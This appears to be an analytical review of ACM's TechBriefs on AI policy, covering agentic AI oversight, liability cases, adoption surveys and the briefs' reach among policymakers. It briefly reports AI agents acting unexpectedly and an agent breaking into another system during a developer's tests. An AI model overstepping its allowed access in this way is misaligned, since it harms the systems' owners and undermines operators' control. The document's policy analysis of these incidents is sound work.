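GMU CARE (2026), at George Mason University, identifies a related design flaw in most agentic systems, which have no component that can block, repair or certify an action before it is taken. Lu and colleagues suggest strict human control, approvals and audits. These would help, but an agent that asks permission for everything saves little work, and a user who has to approve many requests a day will soon stop reading them. Requiring approval only for actions that are costly or hard to undo, such as payments and deletions, seems a better compromise.

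The brief reports that 55% of supply chain leaders expected agents to reduce entry-level hiring. This figure measures expectations and doesn't show how many jobs would be affected. Those expectations could still reduce hiring, because managers who believe that agents will replace junior staff may stop recruiting before anyone has shown that agents can do the work.

The brief's adoption figure should also be read with care. In a 2025 survey of more than 500 technology leaders, 48% were already deploying or adopting agents, according to Compare the Cloud's *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns*. A random sample of 500 would have a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points either way, but the wording of the question probably matters more. In a survey that MIT's business school and Boston Consulting Group published in November 2025, 35% of businesses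 had deployed agents and another 44% planned to do so soon, according to MIT News' *Q&A* (2026). Adoption in that survey was 35% or 79%, depending on whether plans count. A company where one team is trying out an agent also counts the same as one that uses agents everywhere.

These surveys show widespread interest in agents but provide little information about how much work agents do or how well they do it. A survey by the software company Gravitee, which GMU CARE cites, found that 82% of US companies using agents had seen them act unexpectedly. That category is broad, ranging from incorrect decisions to security breaches.

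### Who is liable for an agent's actions?

ACM says in the agentic brief that no case law resolves the question of liability. This still seems correct, but there is more relevant law than the statement may suggest.

Two earlier rulings on simpler AI systems give some guidance. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The same year, a federal judge in California allowed a rejected job applicant to argue that Workday, a supplier of hiring software, could itself be liable for discrimination because it acted on behalf of employers. Neither ruling settles the matter for AI agents, because the Canadian decision came from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts, and the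 Californian one only let the case continue.

California legislators have gone a little further, with a statute that prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026). The law firm concludes that accountability generally falls on the people and organisations behind an agent. In the printer example, the company could not escape liability by saying that the agent had acted on its own. But the statute does not settle the harder part of ACM's question, which is how the company and its suppliers should divide the loss.

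Other federal measures leave that question open too. A presidential executive order of June 2026 told the Department of Justice to prioritise cases against people who deliberately use agents for harmful purposes, which does not help with accidents. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would create a federal framework for consumer agents, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, but it is still only a bill. On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five allied national agencies published the first multinational guidance on agentic AI. Leslie and Rossi had called for this sort of coordination, though guidance does not assign liability. The website Compare the Cloud reports that ACM's brief found that neither this guidance nor the White House's National Policy Framework for AI fully resolves the accountability questions. That assessment is fair,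 and more careful than the website's headline, which describes agents as "acting without legal accountability".

The incidents that AI companies disclosed in September may lead to a clearer answer. Lau and colleagues report that in October the Federal Trade Commission, which was already investigating AI companies for possible consumer protection violations, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent security incidents. But when an agent breaks into another system during a developer's own tests, the developer is also the operator, so responsibility is fairly clear. A ruling on such a case might not settle the dispute between the purchasing company and its suppliers over the printers.

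### Speech recognition, procurement and vibe coding

ACM has also published a brief on automated speech recognition, software that turns speech into text. Lu and colleagues wrote the brief on whether governments should buy or build language models, along with the longer white paper. Their advice varies by country and use. For example, a government might buy a commercial model for routine work and keep more control over the models it uses for sensitive tasks. Some of their advice draws on their work on publicly backed models in Singapore and Switzerland, which gives them useful experience but perhaps also inclines them somewhat toward building.

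Another brief covers "vibe coding", in which people describe the software they want in ordinary language and let AI write, debug and sometimes run it. According to Compare the Cloud's *Vibe coding is making developers faster*, the brief mainly concludes that the practice speeds up development but makes software less secure.

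## Who reads and cites the briefs

ACM writes the TechBriefs mainly for policymakers, but there is little public evidence of how many policymakers read them. For the AI briefs, there are download counts and a few signs of circulation among officials, but no known citation in an official document and no known change in law or policy traced to a brief. Download counts are the weakest evidence, because anyone can download a file. Circulation among officials is stronger evidence, an official citation is stronger still, and a change in law or policy traced to a brief would be the strongest.

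### Downloads

By the end of June 2024, people had downloaded the TechBriefs over 61,000 times, according to the committee's annual report (ACM). Ten issues were out by then, so the average was about 6,100 downloads per issue. Downloads probably vary a lot between issues, because the climate issue had been out for more than two and a half years and the one on automated vehicles for only a few months. ACM does not break the total down by issue, so there is no separate figure for the AI briefs.

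Downloads had totaled nearly 40,000 by early October 2023, insideBIGDATA reported when the generative AI brief came out. They averaged about 2,300 a month over the next nine months, up from about 1,700 a month over the first two years. But ACM had roughly twice as many issues online in the later period, so downloads per issue may well have fallen.

ACM also does not explain what it counts as a download. Its total may include people who opened the same file several times and requests from web crawlers, the programs that search engines use to index pages. NIST, the US standards agency, explains in *What Are Report Downloads?* that it excludes crawlers from its own statistics. It also reports "hits", the number of times a file was opened, separately from "visitors", which counts each user once per file per day. ACM's total may also miss readers, since a legislative aide who emails a brief to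 20 colleagues adds only one download.

Even an accurate download count would not show whether senators' advisers or computer science students were downloading the briefs. ACM has about 100,000 members, and if one in 16 downloaded each issue, they would account for the entire average number of downloads per issue. ACM does not seem to have published a later total that covers the 2026 brief on AI agents.

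### Circulation among officials

The best sign that a brief has circulated in government is a notice on GovCDOIQ, the site for government data officers, about the brief on safer algorithmic systems. The notice links to the brief and reproduces part of its overview, which warns that risks grow as flawed algorithms affect more consequential decisions, such as hiring, lending and sentencing. The writer adapted the summary for this audience by stressing the "significant responsibilities for governments worldwide", although the brief's recommendations also apply to companies.

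So at least one editor thought data officers should know about the brief. It is unknown whether any of them opened it or tested their agency's software differently as a result. The committee also hopes to reach policymakers' staff through the media, but much of the coverage of the AI briefs appeared in trade publications, whose readers work mostly in industry.

### The 2023 principles for generative AI

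ACM itself used the safer algorithmic systems brief in preparing a policy document, *Principles for the Development, Deployment, and Use of Generative AI Technologies*. The USTPC issued the principles on 27 June 2023, and Medsker (2023) lists them as joint work with the European committee. Their introduction, reproduced in *GenAI*, a blog post from ACM's special interest group on AI (SIGAI), acknowledges that the brief informed the document.

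The document contains 13 principles, and their origins limit how much the brief can have contributed.

| Origin | Principles |
|---|---|
| New in 2023 | Limits on deployment and use; ownership; personal data control; correctability |
| Adapted from ACM's 2022 statement | Transparency; auditability and contestability; limiting environmental impacts; security and privacy |
| Reaffirmed from the 2022 statement | Legitimacy; minimising harm; interpretability; maintainability; accountability |

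The 2022 statement set out nine principles for responsible algorithmic systems. ACM (2022) announced it on 1 November, about two months before the brief. All nine principles reappear in the 2023 document. Auditability seems closest to the brief, which recommends audit trails. The principle calls for records of a system's models, algorithms, data and outputs so that they can be checked later. But it was already in the 2022 statement, so the brief can at most have affected how the committees adapted it.

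The four new principles are more promising, and the law firm Baker Botts summarises each one. Under the ownership principle, legislators should update intellectual property law to protect human creators without overly restricting access to permissible data. The personal data principle would let people opt out of having their data used for training. The brief's conclusions contain no counterpart to either principle.

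Correctability, which requires a mechanism for tracking and correcting a model's errors, resembles the brief's advice on monitoring. Under the principle on limits, providers should assess risks on a scale from unacceptable to minimum. This fits the brief's point that risk depends on what is at stake, although the scale is closer to the one in the EU's AI Act, which was still a draft at the time.

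The brief may therefore have contributed to two of the 13 principles, but ACM's experts could easily have written both without it. "Informed by" probably means the committees used it as general background.

Some of the same people were also involved in both the brief and the principles. In the year after the principles came out, Stuart Shapiro, Larry Medsker and James Hendler all served on both the TechBriefs Committee and the USTPC's executive group of seven. The principles are therefore good evidence that the brief was useful within ACM, but they do little to show that it persuaded anyone outside. Baker Botts's summary does not mention the brief, so any lawyers who picked up the brief's ideas there would not have known where they came from.

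### Official citations

The Congressional Research Service, which writes for members of Congress and their staff, cites no TechBrief in the 107 notes of its May 2026 report on facial recognition. The only ACM publication in the notes is a 2025 conference paper on face detectors. A citation would have shown that someone working for policymakers had found a brief and thought it worth relying on.

The Congressional Research Service cites more than research papers and government documents. To show that organisations define facial recognition differently, it quotes an Amazon web page and explainers from two research organisations, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Elsewhere it cites a survey by ExpressVPN, a company that sells privacy software. ACM's facial recognition brief would have fitted in well among these sources. The brief dates from 2022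 and the two explainers from 2019 and 2021, so its age does not explain its absence either. The analysts may not have known about it.

The National Academies' 2024 report on facial recognition provides weaker evidence. The first 22 notes in its chapter on the technology do not cite the brief, but most of them support a history of recognition algorithms, for which engineering papers are the natural sources.

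Web searches turn up no official citation of the other AI briefs, but they could have missed one, because search engines unevenly index the many government audits, parliamentary papers and consultation responses. Officials also use many sources that they never cite. For example, an aide who reads the brief on AI agents before a hearing may ask a better question about liability without recording its source.

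A policy change would be even harder to trace to the briefs, partly because their recommendations are so general. The AI Act imposes stricter duties on riskier systems, much as the generative AI brief recommends, but the European Commission proposed this in April 2021, more than two years before the brief was published. Ben Shneiderman's idea of a national algorithms safety board would have been easier to trace into a bill, but ACM's summary of his brief does not mention it.

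### Formal submissions

ACM's regional committees can reach officials more directly. In the year to June 2024, the USTPC produced 11 policy documents and sent nine of them to government bodies, according to Medsker. The nine included comments to the Office of Management and Budget on federal agencies' use of AI, to the Copyright Office on AI and copyright, and to the Food and Drug Administration on AI in drug development. The TechBriefs Committee produced four issues that year.

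Many of these submissions answered a request from the agency, so someone there was expecting them. They also leave a public record. NIST's website still holds ACM's *Comments in Response to RFI on NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021), with a docket number. Readers can compare the comments with the framework NIST published in 2023. NIST certainly received the comments, but similar wording would not prove that ACM had influenced NIST.

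The European Commission invited ACM's Europe TPC to contribute to its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the AI Act's rules on safety, transparency and copyright. ACM (2025) announced in its summer newsletter that the code now incorporated "several of those recommendations". ACM did not identify them, and other groups may have asked for the same things. To test whether ACM influenced the code, a researcher would have to find a recommendation that ACM made and few others did, then check whether it first appeared in a draft written after ACM's submission.

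Submissions do not always have an effect, or at least not quickly. The same newsletter describes two other papers that the Europe TPC sent to the Commission, one on environmental disclosure under the AI Act and one on data centres that made five recommendations. ACM claims no effect for either. Still, ACM does not seem to have made even a general claim of effect for a TechBrief.

The difference has more to do with the submissions' better timing and more specific advice than with their purpose. Medsker describes the USTPC as "non-lobbying" and says its mission is to help policymakers and their staff make technically informed decisions, which could also describe the TechBriefs. A brief on generative AI may reach an official a year before she needs it or a month after the vote, whereas a consultation response arrives while she is still working on the text.

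The briefs may indirectly help the USTPC write its comments, because many of the same experts work on both. Six of the seven people who wrote the automated vehicles brief were USTPC members, so the committee could draw on what they learned in its later comments, though nobody outside could measure the effect.

### Reaching policymakers' staff

The TechBriefs Committee knew in 2024 that it needed closer contact with its main audience. At ACM's request, it drew up a strategic plan that emphasised responding to policymakers' priorities and finding more expert reviewers. For the year to June 2025, it planned to look for better ways to connect with policymakers' staff and increase their interest in the briefs. It also wanted to make the series better known among ACM members, especially on the regional committees.

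Staff are a sensible audience because they prepare hearings and help draft bills. But in its annual report, the committee gives no method for reaching them and no target, and the only milestone it celebrates is the number of downloads, which could double without any more aides reading a brief. Counting the offices that asked for a briefing, or the aides who came back with questions, would be more informative. The regional committees could also attach the relevant TechBrief to each formal comment, if they do not already, since the agency will be reading about the subject anyway.

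The committee told the public relations firms that the briefs are too short for many graphics, which is a good reason to leave the four pages as they are. But the firms also wanted livelier web pages to introduce the briefs, and a chart on those pages would take no space from the argument.

After ACM added the data privacy issue in 2024, the series' web page still listed election auditing and trust in AI as subjects for future briefs, although ACM had already published both. The committee was considering an illustrated cover, which might persuade more visitors to open a brief but would do little to reach aides who have never heard of the series.

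The AI briefs show the committee's mixed success in making the content international. The facial recognition brief measured the spread of regulation by the number of Americans living under restrictions, which is of limited use to an official in Kenya or India. The brief on safer algorithmic systems is more useful internationally because its recommendations do not depend on any country's institutions.

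Local experts could help with this, and the USTPC planned in 2024 to encourage new technology policy committees in other parts of the world. In his annual report, Medsker also hoped that ACM could take part in a UN conference on financing for development in Seville the following year. ACM held a session there on AI and sustainable development. Mohan Kankanhalli, a member of the Technology Policy Council, gave the keynote, and Virginia Dignum, the council's co-chair, helped to moderate the panel. The conference gave the council a chance to meet officials from many countries in person, though ACM's account of the session does not mention the TechBriefs.
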